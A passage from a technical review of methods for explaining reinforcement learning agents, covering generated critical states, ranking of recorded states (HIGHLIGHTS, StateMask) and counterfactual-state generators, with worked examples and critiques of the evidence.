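This loss lets a researcher draw a point from a standard Gaussian and expect it to decode to a plausible frame. Otherwise, the encoder could place frames anywhere in the latent space, and a random point would probably not decode to anything recognisable.

However, the small value of $\lambda$ makes the constraint loose. If a frame has means of 1 and spreads of 0.1 in all 100 dimensions, the divergence is about 231, but it adds only 0.023 to the total loss, compared with 0.3 for the missing ball in the example above. The encoder can therefore map each frame to a small region of the latent space with little penalty. This preserves detail, but it may leave gaps between regions, where the decoder has had little training.

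Newer generative models can still miss small but decisive details. *AnySafe* (2025), which develops safety filters that can adapt to new constraints, found that the unmodified latent spaces of two models missed fine differences in position. In a simulated driving task, this led to poor estimates of which states were safe. *AnySafe* adds a small network that maps the latent space to one that keeps only features relevant to the user's definition of failure. Rupprecht and colleagues instead choose which details to preserve by how sensitive the agent is to them. This suits questions about what the agent responds to, but it can miss dangers the agent doesn't respond to.

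### Data and computing time

Rupprecht and colleagues train a separate generator for each agent, using 10,000 frames of that agent's play. The agent chooses a random action 10% of the time, which adds some variety. The encoder has four image-processing stages, and the decoder reverses them to produce a 128 by 128 image, which the researchers crop to the agent's 84 by 84 input. The generator's images are in colour to make them easier for people to interpret, and a fixed formula converts them to grey for the agent.

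Training the generative model takes 2,000 passes through the frames in batches of 16, or 1.25 million updates. This takes about four hours on one Nvidia Titan Xp graphics card. The Atari agents were double DQNs trained for two million steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so 10,000 frames cover only about 11 minutes of play, even if the agent receives only every fourth frame. Situations that occur only late in a long game may be missing from the training data. The generator might produce some of them by combining familiar elements, but it has no examples of an enemy that first appears in a later level.

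The method leaves the agent unchanged, so it also works on agents that someone else trained. Rupprecht and colleagues demonstrated this on a downloaded Seaquest agent trained with ACKTR, an actor-critic algorithm, without changing the generator's settings. But unlike a blur or occlusion map, the method requires the agent's weights, because both the generator's training and the later search backpropagate gradients through the agent.

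### Searching the latent space

Once the generator is trained, the search leaves both networks fixed and adjusts a latent distribution $x = (\mu, \sigma)$. It minimises a quantity called the energy:

$$E(x) = T\bigl(A(g(x, z))\bigr) + \alpha R(x), \qquad R(x) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(x,\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr)$$

The target function $T$ measures whether the agent responds as specified. The regulariser $R$ penalises distributions unlike the Gaussian on which the generator was trained, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty.

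The search starts from a random latent vector $x$. At each step, the decoder generates a frame from $x$, the agent evaluates it, and the target function turns the agent's output into one number. The procedure then calculates how $E$ changes with each of the 200 numbers in $x$ and adjusts them slightly to lower $E$. Different starting vectors can lead to different frames, so Rupprecht and colleagues show several random samples for each question instead of a single best answer.

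The value of $\alpha$ can determine which candidate the search selects. Suppose one candidate has a target value of 2 and a divergence of 3, while another has a target value of 0.5 and a divergence of 40. With $\alpha = 0.01$, their energies are 2.03 and 0.9, so the search selects the second. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 2.3 and 4.5, so it selects the first. A weak penalty gives more extreme responses from less typical states, while a strong one gives ordinary states that may barely produce the target response.

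The regulariser $R$ is lowest when $x$ equals the standard Gaussian, which describes the generator's whole range of frames rather than any single one. To reach a particular situation, the search has to move the means or narrow the spreads, and either change increases $R$. A low $R$ means that the latent points could plausibly have come up in the generator's training, but the decoder may still produce a frame from them that is impossible in the game.

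*Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) combines the same components for a different purpose, using a critic's gradient to improve an agent's training data. The method starts from a recorded situation, generates several possible actions, and adjusts each slightly to raise the critic's rating. A learned model then predicts what would follow each action, and the method keeps only the first action and first predicted state of the best-rated sequence. This search stays closer to recorded experience than the one by Rupprecht and colleagues, which can change the entire situation. Staying close is sensible for producing training data, but a search for unknown weaknesses has to move further from recorded experience.

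### Target functions

The simplest question is which states make the agent value a particular action. Minimising the target $T_{left} = -Q_{left}$ finds states in which a DQN values moving left highly, because it makes $Q_{left}$ as large as possible. In Beamrider, this produced a scene in which moving left avoids an enemy. But a high $Q_{left}$ doesn't guarantee that left is the best action, since the other Q-values may be just as high. Replacing $Q_{left}$ with the advantage of moving left would direct the search towards states in which left is better than the alternatives.

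Other targets use all the Q-values $q = (q_1, \ldots, q_m)$. To find states in which even the best action has a low value, Rupprecht and colleagues minimise a soft maximum:

$$T^-(q) = \sum_i p_i\, q_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta q_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta q_j)}$$

This is a weighted average in which higher Q-values get more weight. It is close to the ordinary maximum when $\beta$ is large and to the plain average when $\beta$ is near zero. The soft version changes smoothly when one action overtakes another as the best, which helps gradient descent.

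A corresponding soft minimum, $T^+(q) = -T^-(-q)$, is close to the lowest Q-value. It is high only if every action is good. The difference between the two measures how much the choice of action matters:

$$T^\pm(q) = T^-(q) - T^+(q)$$

The paper's search minimises the energy, but $T^+$ and $T^\pm$ as printed are quantities to maximise, so an implementation has to use $-T^+$ and $-T^\pm$ in the energy. Minimising the printed $T^+$ would find states in which the worst action is as bad as possible, and minimising $T^\pm$ would find states in which the choice of action doesn't matter. The printed $T^-$ and $T_{left}$ already have the right sign.

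The table gives the values for four invented sets of Q-values with $\beta = 1$.

| Q-values | Soft maximum, $T^-$ | Soft minimum, $T^+$ | Gap, $T^\pm$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 4.86 | 1.04 | 3.82 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 4.96 | 1.14 | 3.82 |

Among the first three rows, a search for a low best value selects (1, 1, 1), one for a high worst value selects (5, 5, 5), and one for a wide gap selects (5, 1, 1). Only (5, 1, 1) is a critical state, because in the other two the agent's value estimate is the same for every action.

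As the last row shows, a search using $T^\pm$ can't distinguish a state where the agent only has to avoid one bad action (Q-values of 5, 5 and 1) from one where it has to find the single good action (5, 1 and 1), because both have a gap of 3.82. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes an alternative from Huang and colleagues, who count a state as critical if its Q-values differ greatly or if the policy's action probabilities have very low entropy, meaning that the policy strongly prefers one action. If a softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities, the entropy is 0.18 for (5, 1, 1) and 0.74 for (5, 5, 1), so entropy distinguishes the two states.

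The gap also depends on $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap for (5, 1, 1) falls from 3.82 to 0.70, although the agent's choice is the same. Researchers therefore have to adjust $\beta$ to compare the gaps of agents with different reward scales.

Rupprecht and colleagues also use the sum of all Q-values, $S^+$, which is proportional to the expected return after a random first action. Q-values of (9, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3) have the same sum, but their soft minimums are about 0 and 3. Maximizing the sum can therefore produce a state with one excellent action and several useless ones, while maximizing the soft minimum favors states in which no action is bad.

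An actor-critic agent has no Q-values, so its targets must be defined differently. Only the differences between its logits matter, so a low maximum logit does not indicate danger. A search for poor situations should minimise the critic's state value instead. The difference between the highest and lowest logits measures how strongly the policy prefers one action to another, not how much reward is at stake.

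Even for a DQN, $T^-$ favors states with low expected reward, which are not always dangerous. In Seaquest, it produced a state where the submarine has no oxygen and the game is about to end. In Kung Fu Master, it produced a scene without enemies, where the agent is safe but has no way to score.

A search for low values will also miss a dangerous state if the agent wrongly rates it as promising. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead trains a separate classifier, which doesn't depend on the agent's values, to recognise failures from points in a world model's latent space. The classifier's output is negative for failures, so adding it to $-T^+$ would combine the two approaches. Minimising this sum would search for states that the classifier marks as failures but in which the agent expects every action to go well. The framework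 of Rupprecht and colleagues allows such a target because users can define $T$ freely, but somebody has to supply examples of failure to train the classifier.

### Playing on rebuilt frames

Before trusting the answers, a researcher needs to know whether the generator preserves the information the agent uses. Rupprecht and colleagues tested this with what they called "generator goggles". At each step of play, the encoder and decoder rebuilt the real frame, and the agent saw only the rebuilt version. If the generator preserved everything relevant, the agent's score would stay the same.

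| Game | Original frames | Frames from the full method | Frames from a plain VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | 14 | −8 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 31 | Below 31 |

Pong scores are the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. The agent therefore won clearly with the original frames and lost with those from the plain VAE, which mostly left out the ball. With frames from the full method, the agent regained its original score. This is strong evidence that these frames contain the information the agent needs for ordinary Pong play.

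In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and avoids enemies, the agent lost just over half its score. The full method did better than the plain VAE, as it did in all the games tested, but it still lost or distorted something important. The score doesn't show how often this happened, because one badly drawn enemy could end a game early even if nearly all the other frames were accurate.

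This makes the Q*bert agent's responses harder to interpret. Suppose a search for low values produces a frame to which the agent gives a very low value. The agent may have recognised a bad situation, or the generator may have drawn a safe situation badly. The search could favour such mistakes, because it looks for extreme responses whatever their cause. If the generator can't draw a certain enemy clearly, the search may also miss states in which that enemy is the main danger.

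We could judge these answers by measuring how much rebuilding recorded frames changes their Q-values. If rebuilding typically shifts the Q-values by 1, a gap of 0.5 between the Q-values of two actions in a generated state is no evidence that the choice matters there. A gap of 5 is more convincing, although errors may be larger in unfamiliar parts of the latent space than on recorded frames.

That reservation applies to Pong too. The goggles test rebuilds frames that occur in play, while the search can reach latent points that no recorded frame produced. An agent can play perfectly on rebuilt frames and still respond erratically to the frames the search finds.

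A matching score also doesn't guarantee that the agent uses what people see in a frame. The agreement loss trains the generator to reproduce this agent's outputs, so a faint pattern that triggers the right Q-value would help the score as much as a clearly drawn ball. Having a second, separately trained agent play on the same rebuilt frames would help test this. If it also kept its score, the frames would probably contain the ball itself, since a pattern tuned to one network is less likely to work on another.

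## What did the generated states reveal, and would recorded play have shown it?

Rupprecht and colleagues generated states for about 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. Most of the pictures only illustrate what an agent seems to value. In Kung Fu Master, for example, a search for states with a wide gap between Q-values produced a picture of a weakened fighter with enemies on both sides. They took this to mean that the order of attack was critical. Three results concern weaknesses: a submarine that didn't surface for oxygen, a car that braked on empty roads, and a car that didn't treat hitting pedestrians as dangerous. They checked the submarine and pedestrian results by letting the agents play.

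### Low oxygen in Seaquest

Rupprecht and colleagues searched for Seaquest states that gave each action a high Q-value. For every action, many of the generated states showed a low or very low oxygen meter. Moving up is the only sensible action in such a state, so high Q-values for the other actions suggest that the agent expects to keep scoring without surfacing. They concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. When they then ran it for several games, it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions with enemies.

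This is their best-supported finding, because the samples led to a prediction about play that could have proved false. The samples alone are weaker evidence. An agent that usually suffocates spends a lot of time with little oxygen, so many of the 10,000 frames used to train the generator probably show a low oxygen meter. If 40% of them do, about 40% of the generated samples would too, even if the search had no effect on the meter. Counting the low meters in samples generated without a target would show how much the search adds.

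This base rate matters because low oxygen also appeared in searches with other targets. The low-value search described earlier produced a submarine with no oxygen. A search for wide gaps on the ACKTR agent also produced low oxygen, which Rupprecht and colleagues interpreted as showing a choice between surviving and suffocating. Low oxygen was therefore used as evidence that one agent had missed the danger and that another had noticed it.

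The low-value result suggests a more precise account of the first agent's flaw. The agent may predict the end of the game once the oxygen is gone, but not act early enough to prevent it. Its discount factor is 0.95, so a reward 60 steps away counts for less than 5% of its value, and losing all rewards after that hardly lowers the Q-values.

Recorded play would have shown this flaw, since the check was to watch the agent play. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found it in the generator's training frames, but argue that reviewing a handful of samples is much easier. That is true compared with looking through 10,000 frames, but counting the causes of death in a few games would be easier still, if a researcher thought to do it.

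### Braking on an empty road

Rupprecht and colleagues trained an A2C agent in the driving simulator to drive fast without swerving or hitting pedestrians. It received eight frames at a time, each with a grey image, the distance to every surface, and a segmentation map that labels pixels as road, car, person and so on. When they searched for states in which the agent would brake, cars and people were prominent, but one of the three samples they show has an empty road. They describe this as a flaw and note that inappropriate braking is a well-known problem in automated driving.

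The picture shows only the segmentation map of the first frame. A hazard could appear in one of the seven later frames, or the generated distances could indicate an obstacle that the map doesn't show. The agent may also be responding to a badly generated image. Rupprecht and colleagues don't report how often the agent braked on empty roads in the simulator, so this finding is only a hypothesis.

A short program could search recorded play for every moment when the agent braked with no car, person or red light nearby. If it found none in many hours of driving, the generated state would either be very rare or show something that doesn't happen in the simulator.

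### Dangers missing from the samples

The third finding comes from a second agent, which received only segmentation maps, four at a time. Rupprecht and colleagues trained it among careful pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They intended this to resemble data from real roads, where people rarely run in front of cars. They then searched for states in which the agent expected a low return. The samples contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the agent did not recognise how serious such a collision would be. To test this, they put the agent among pedestrians who looked at their phones while crossing, and it ran people over.

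The search may have found no near-collisions because the agent did not give them a low value, as Rupprecht and colleagues concluded. Alternatively, the generator may have been unable to produce them, because it learned from frames of the agent driving among careful pedestrians. In that case, the search would have found none even if the agent gave them the lowest value.

The test with distracted pedestrians doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Careful pedestrians gave the agent little chance to learn about near-collisions and kept them out of the generator's data. We would therefore expect both the missing samples and the later accidents, whatever value the agent assigned to a person in front of the car. The accidents don't show what that value was either, because an actor-critic agent can predict a low return in a dangerous state and still choose the wrong action.

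A more direct test would be to record near-collisions among the distracted pedestrians and feed those frames to the original agent's critic. A predicted return that stayed high as a person came closer would support the conclusion about the agent's valuation. If it fell sharply, the generator would be the more likely reason for the missing samples. Another option is to train a new generator on frames that include near-collisions and repeat the search on the same agent.

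The paper presents 16 samples for this search, which also limits what the absence of near-collisions can show. If near-collisions made up 10% of what the search could return, 16 independent samples would miss them all 19% of the time. If they made up 5%, the samples would miss them all 44% of the time. Their share would have to exceed about 17% for the chance of missing them all to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

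People may not notice missing states, either. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) showed participants sets of critical states from Pong. One set left out balls approaching from above, which suggested that the policy would miss them. Participants did not trust this policy significantly less than one with a complete set. They trusted a policy much less when they saw it take a wrong action. Those who saw sets with missing or unnecessary states tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

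The 10,000 recorded frames would have shown no near-collisions either, if the pedestrians behaved as intended. A researcher could then have concluded that nobody had tested the agent in such situations, without making any claim about how it valued them. That alone would have justified running the test with distracted pedestrians.

Even with a better generator, a search for low-value states would miss near-collisions if the agent rated them as safe. The Seaquest search instead looked for high Q-values, and people noticed that the resulting states were dangerous. A search for high-value states with a person close to the car could reveal the driving agent's mistake in the same way, if the generator had learned to draw such scenes.

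Good-looking samples don't show that the agent's value estimates are meaningful. Rupprecht and colleagues generated reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, although their agent had not learned to play it. Searching for states that such an agent rates as low-value can return a clear picture that has little to do with danger.

### How new the generated states are

Rupprecht and colleagues say their method has an advantage over searching an agent's stored experience because it can generate states that were never recorded. To measure novelty, they compared each generated state with the training frame closest to it in squared pixel difference. They counted a pixel as different if any of its channels differed by more than 25%. The results appear to come from the driving simulator, because the discussion mentions roads, buildings and sky.

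| Share of pixels that differ from the nearest training frame | Share of generated samples |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | 99% |
| More than 20% | 73% |
| More than 30% | 16% |
| More than 40% | 4% |
| More than 50% | 1% |
| More than 60% | 1% |
| More than 70% | 0% |

On average, a quarter of the pixels differed. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't simply copy its training frames, but it is a poor measure of whether the situations are new. If the sky fills 40% of a frame and the generator makes it 30% darker, 40% of the pixels differ, although nothing relevant to driving has changed. Moving a 300-pixel person from the pavement into the road could create the most dangerous situation in the set, yet it changes at most 600 pixels of a 128 by 128 image, or 3.7%.

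Some of the difference may also come from errors in the generated image. Rebuilding training frames and comparing them with the originals would show how large these errors are. Comparing new recorded frames with the training set would show how much ordinary frames differ from one another. Without both figures, we can't tell whether a difference of 25% is large.

The pixel comparison would also count a state as new if it could never occur in play. In Breakout, a frame with two balls is impossible because the game uses only one. The game could draw a frame with a single brick missing from the top row, but play could not lead to it because the intact rows below would have blocked the ball. A researcher can check that a state is possible by recreating it in the simulator. To show that it is reachable, they need a sequence of moves that leads to it from the start of a game.

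Rupprecht and colleagues also compared one generated Seaquest frame with recorded frames. They note that searching by pixels was not very meaningful because the background dominated the result, so they looked for the recorded frame that was closest according to the target function. It showed the submarine in a similar situation, but with the enemies in different places. In this example, a researcher who ranked recorded frames by the same target function would have found much the same situation.

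### Ranking recorded states by Q-values

Other researchers had already developed ways to select important states from recorded play. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The gap target of Rupprecht and colleagues approaches this difference as its sharpness $\beta$ increases. The two methods therefore search for nearly the same kind of state, one in recorded play and the other in a generator's output.

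HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through simulated games and keeps a short list of the most important states so far. When the list is full, a more important new state replaces the least important one. In the experiments, it processed 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states each. Each clip included the states leading up to an important state and the ten after it, because a single frame may mean little without context.

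The five clips can all show similar events, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar one already on the list. This leaves room for less important states of other kinds. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also maximises the diversity of its clips and adds further selection criteria. It reports that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of the agent's behaviour a clip was meant to highlight.

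Huang and colleagues use two other rules. One is the low-entropy rule mentioned earlier. The other compares the best Q-value with $\bar Q(s)$, the plain average of the Q-values of all actions, and selects states in which

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar Q(s) > t$$

Here $t$ is a threshold. The table applies the three rules to invented Q-values, with a softmax supplying the action probabilities.

| Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Entropy |
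|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.67 | 0.18 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| 5, 4.9, −20 | 25 | 8.37 | 0.69 |

HIGHLIGHTS and the gap target each score the first two states equally, while both of Huang and colleagues' rules rate the first as more critical. In the third state, one terrible action makes both gaps very large, even though the agent is really choosing between two good actions. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem for games with many possible actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one.

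The entropy rule depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is almost certain of its action everywhere, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the policy for acting randomly where the choice matters little, but they still found the Q-value rule more reliable. A policy can raise its entropy without varying its behaviour, for example by spreading probability over several steering commands that the simulator caps at the same maximum.

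One study of a simulated car on a motorway recorded 10,000 time steps and took the 10% with the largest gaps. It grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters by the activity of the network's last hidden layer, then showed people the most critical state from each cluster. This method always produces ten states, so getting ten doesn't mean the recording contained ten serious dangers.

The evidence for both methods comes mainly from how well people judged agents after seeing the selected states. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, the odds of picking the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, people took control significantly more often from the worse of two policies than from the better one after seeing critical states, but not after seeing random states or a minute of driving. These results show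 that the selected states were informative, but not that either method found every important state.

Both methods depend on the agent's own Q-values, so they can miss the same states as the generated search. If a driving agent assigns the same Q-value to braking for a pedestrian and to not braking, the gap is zero and neither method selects the state. The Seaquest agent's low-oxygen states might be missing for the same reason, if its Q-values there were high for every action. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent's importance scores may miss the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability can act alike in the selected states, which makes their summaries look similar, so it summarises the disagreements between agents instead.

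A recording of play can miss rare events. If a danger occurs once in 100,000 steps on average, a recording of 10,000 steps has about a 10% chance of including it. A generator trained on a recording that missed the danger would have no example of it to copy either.

*From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, still used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in a user study. Replacing clips with text changes how people receive a summary, but it doesn't reveal dangers missing from the recorded games.

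### Ranking recorded states by the return

Two methods from 2023 avoid the agent's value estimates. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* uses only recordings and their returns. It trains one network to predict the return from the sequence of states, then uses that network to train a second, which outputs a mask scoring each state's importance to the return. The method does not need the policy or a record of its actions, so it could be applied to an agent whose network is unavailable.

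A state can be useful for predicting the return without being critical. A frame that shows a wrecked car predicts a low return very well, so the mask could highlight it and miss the earlier decision that mattered, when braking would still have helped. Replaying the game from the highlighted state with a different action would show whether the choice there mattered, but this requires a simulator as well as a video.

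Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, test the effect of the agent's actions by replacing some of them with random ones. They train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it. With $\bar\pi$ as the original policy, $\pi$ as the policy with replacements, and $\eta$ as the expected total reward, training minimises

$$\lvert \eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) \rvert$$

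The mask could achieve this by never replacing an action, so the method also requires it to replace a minimum share of them. A step is important if the mask rarely replaces the action there. In Pong, the most important steps were when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle. Random moves made little difference while the ball was moving away.

Across ten games, the total reward with replacements differed from the original by 5.2% on average and 15% at most. To test the rankings, Cheng and colleagues made the agent act randomly during the stretch of play that each method rated most important. In every game, the reward changed most when they used the stretch StateMask chose. This test favours StateMask because its training also uses random actions, much as testing with black pixels favours saliency maps made with black patches.

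They also attacked the agents during the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table gives the average fall in the agent's win rate, in percentage points. EDGE is an earlier method that fits a statistical model to recorded games.

| Game | Ranked by state value | Ranked by Q-value gap | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.4 | 36.2 | 63.0 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 14.8 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 35.9 |
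| Connect 4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 18.6 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 77.3 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS and the work of Huang and colleagues as sources for the first column, but both methods use gaps between Q-values, not the state value. In Pong, the state value can be highest after the ball has passed the opponent, when an attack achieves nothing. The second column, which uses the best Q-value minus an average, is a fairer comparison with Huang and colleagues' method. StateMask still did better in all five games, but by only 5 to 13 points outside Pong. Its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 was about 2 points, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 1.6 over repeated runs.

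StateMask also helped improve agents slightly. Cheng and colleagues retrained the agents from the start of the stretch that each method rated most important. In the four games in the main results, StateMask raised the winning rate by 0.5 to 2.4 points, more than the other methods did.

Because StateMask measures actual rewards, it can detect a danger that the agent's value estimates miss. If a car drives towards a person without braking, a random action will sometimes prevent the accident and change the total reward. But this works only if the simulator contains people who step in front of cars, so StateMask would have found no such accident among the careful pedestrians.

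Random actions can also fail to reveal the importance of a long, deliberate sequence. The Seaquest submarine needs many upward moves to reach the surface, and random moves would rarely get it there. StateMask might therefore rate low-oxygen states as unimportant even though surfacing would save the agent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that positive and negative effects can also cancel out. If random actions at one step lose 10 points and random actions at another gain 10, replacing both leaves the total unchanged, and StateMask can rate both decisions as unimportant even though each affects the score.

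## Which change to a state would make the agent act differently?

Rupprecht and colleagues' searches return whole scenes, so a person still has to guess which part of a scene caused the agent's response. The cause is easier to identify with a counterfactual state, which is a version of a given state changed as little as possible so that the agent takes a different action. If a Pac-Man agent turns left but would turn right if one ghost were removed from the frame, that ghost is probably part of the reason it turns left.

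*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea for agents that play from screen images, and *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account. The researchers trained a generator to draw counterfactual states and looked for simpler methods to compare it with. An existing technique that edits pixels directly either left the frame unchanged or covered it in "snow". Looking up the most similar recorded frame in which the agent chose a different action gave realistic images, but even among 25 million frames, the best match was sometimes a very different scene.

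### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

Olson and colleagues split the agent's network in two. The first part, $A$, turns a frame $s$ into the 256 numbers of the last hidden layer, $z = A(s)$. The second part, $\pi$, turns $z$ into action probabilities. A new encoder $E$ compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and a generator $G$ rebuilds the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Training minimises

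$$\lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert^2$$

The plan is to keep $E(s)$, replace the action probabilities, and see what the generator draws. This loss alone isn't enough, because if the 16 numbers already encode where the enemies are, the generator can redraw the frame without using the action probabilities, and changing them later has no effect.

A discriminator $D$ solves this problem. It learns to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$, and the encoder's penalty is $-\lambda H(D(E(s)))$, where $H$ is the entropy. The penalty is lowest when the discriminator rates all actions as equally likely, so the encoder has to drop whatever reveals the action, and the generator must get that information from the action probabilities. Olson and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ to 50. A much larger value produces unrealistic frames, and a much smaller one produces frames that hardly change.

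The encoder drops anything that predicts the action, whether or not the agent uses it. In the Pong example where the opponent's paddle follows the ball, both objects predict the agent's move, so the generator may shift both even if the agent responds to only one.

One test with a known answer supports the method. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, and the ship stayed in place in every counterfactual state they generated for that agent. The ship's position presumably revealed little about the agent's actions, so the encoder could keep it.

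The generator also has to preserve small objects such as bullets. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weight the pixels by saliency. Olson and colleagues instead ignore reconstruction errors of up to about 2 brightness levels out of 255, so that thousands of tiny background errors don't outweigh a missing bullet.

### Moving towards another action

To generate a frame in which the agent would move right, Olson and colleagues search for an internal state of the agent that leads to that action, and use the action probabilities that follow from it. Setting the probability of "move right" to 1 would be simpler, but the agent may never produce such a distribution, in which case the generator hasn't learned to draw a matching frame.

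Olson and colleagues search a compressed version of the agent's internal state $z$, because many combinations of its 256 numbers correspond to nothing the agent would compute. A Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE, compresses $z$ into 128 numbers, $z_w = E_W(z)$, and its decoder $D_W$ turns them back into $z$. Its training keeps likely internal states close together, so the search is less likely to land on an unlikely one. As a check, they let the agent choose its actions from the rebuilt internal states, and its average score stayed the same.

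For a desired action $a'$, gradient descent then minimises

$$\lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w), a')\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the new internal state close to the original, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. Suppose one point has a squared distance of 0.3 and gives $a'$ a probability of 0.6, while another has a squared distance of 0.9 and a probability of 0.95. Their totals are −0.62 and −2.10, so the search selects the second, although the first already makes $a'$ the most likely action. The search therefore does not find the smallest change that would alter the decision.

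Finally, the generator draws the counterfactual state using only the original $E(s)$ and the new action probabilities. If the agent would move right either because an enemy had gone or because the ship was elsewhere, the probabilities don't determine which change to draw. This may explain some of the failures. In one Seaquest example, the generator drew two submarines, although no training frame contained two.

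Olson and colleagues make small changes visible by taking the absolute difference between the two frames, blurring it and laying it over the original in a bright colour. The result looks like a saliency map but, unlike a blur map, can also highlight an empty area. In another Seaquest example, the agent would turn around and fire only if an enemy appeared on the left. But the difference image also includes the generator's drawing errors. Subtracting the generator's reconstruction of the original frame, instead of the frame itself, would remove many of them.

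### Translating frames from one action to another

None of the loss functions above measures whether the agent takes the desired action in the finished image. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by treating the task as image translation, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. It groups frames by the action the agent takes in them, such as moving left or moving right, and trains a generator to translate between the groups.

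The generator $G(s,a')$ receives a frame and the desired action. A discriminator learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action from a frame. The generator learns to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real and as belonging to $a'$. A third loss translates each frame to the new action and back again:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1$$

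This loss discourages unnecessary changes, because a generator that changed the maze as well as the ghost would have to restore both. It may also discourage necessary changes, such as deleting a ghost, because the generator has to put the ghost back in the same place, which is hard unless the translated frame contains some trace of it.

Training requires only frames and the actions the agent took in them, so the method works on an agent whose network is unavailable. Huber and colleagues removed random moves and duplicate frames from the data and balanced the actions. Without this cleaning, the share of successful counterfactuals for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

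The table compares the method with Olson and colleagues' method. Validity is the percentage of generated frames in which the agent takes the desired action. The three Pac-Man agents had different rewards, and the flawed Space Invaders agent couldn't see its ship.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson | Unchanged pixel values, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged pixel values, Olson | Seconds per frame, GANterfactual-RL | Seconds per frame, Olson |
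|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% | 0.011 | 0.085 |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% | 0.011 | 0.566 |
| Pac-Man, survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% | 0.011 | 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% | 0.011 | 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL is faster because it needs only one forward pass and no gradient search. It also changes fewer pixel values, although the average change was below 1% of the brightness range for both methods.

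The agents had five actions in Pac-Man and six in Space Invaders. If they chose each action equally often, regardless of the desired action, validity would be about 20% in Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders. Four of the five results for the older method are close to these levels.

The test may have lowered the scores. These agents receive four successive frames, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one, so Huber and colleagues repeated it four times. The input therefore showed no motion. Repeating an original frame four times and counting how often the agent still chose the same action would show how much this matters.

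### Restricting changes to salient regions

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, combine counterfactual states with saliency maps. Their generator produces all four frames, so the agent receives consistent movement. It also receives a saliency map $m$ of the original state, with values between 0 and 1, and pays a penalty for changes outside the salient regions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1$$

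The penalty for changing a pixel by 0.5 is 0.05 where the saliency is 0.9, and 0.45 where it is 0.1. Another loss compares the saliency map that the generator predicts for the new state with the map computed from the agent. In a test on simulated motorway driving, the penalty reduced the share of changed pixels from 78% to 55%, and the saliency prediction raised validity from 77% to 95%. With both, validity was 100% and the share of changed pixels was 58%.

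The next table gives results for DQN agents. Each entry shows validity first, then the percentage of pixels changed.

| Environment | Olson | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 99.8 / 99.3 | 73.9 / 79.5 | 100 / 57.9 |
| Roundabout | Training failed | 81.7 / 100 | 100 / 48.5 |
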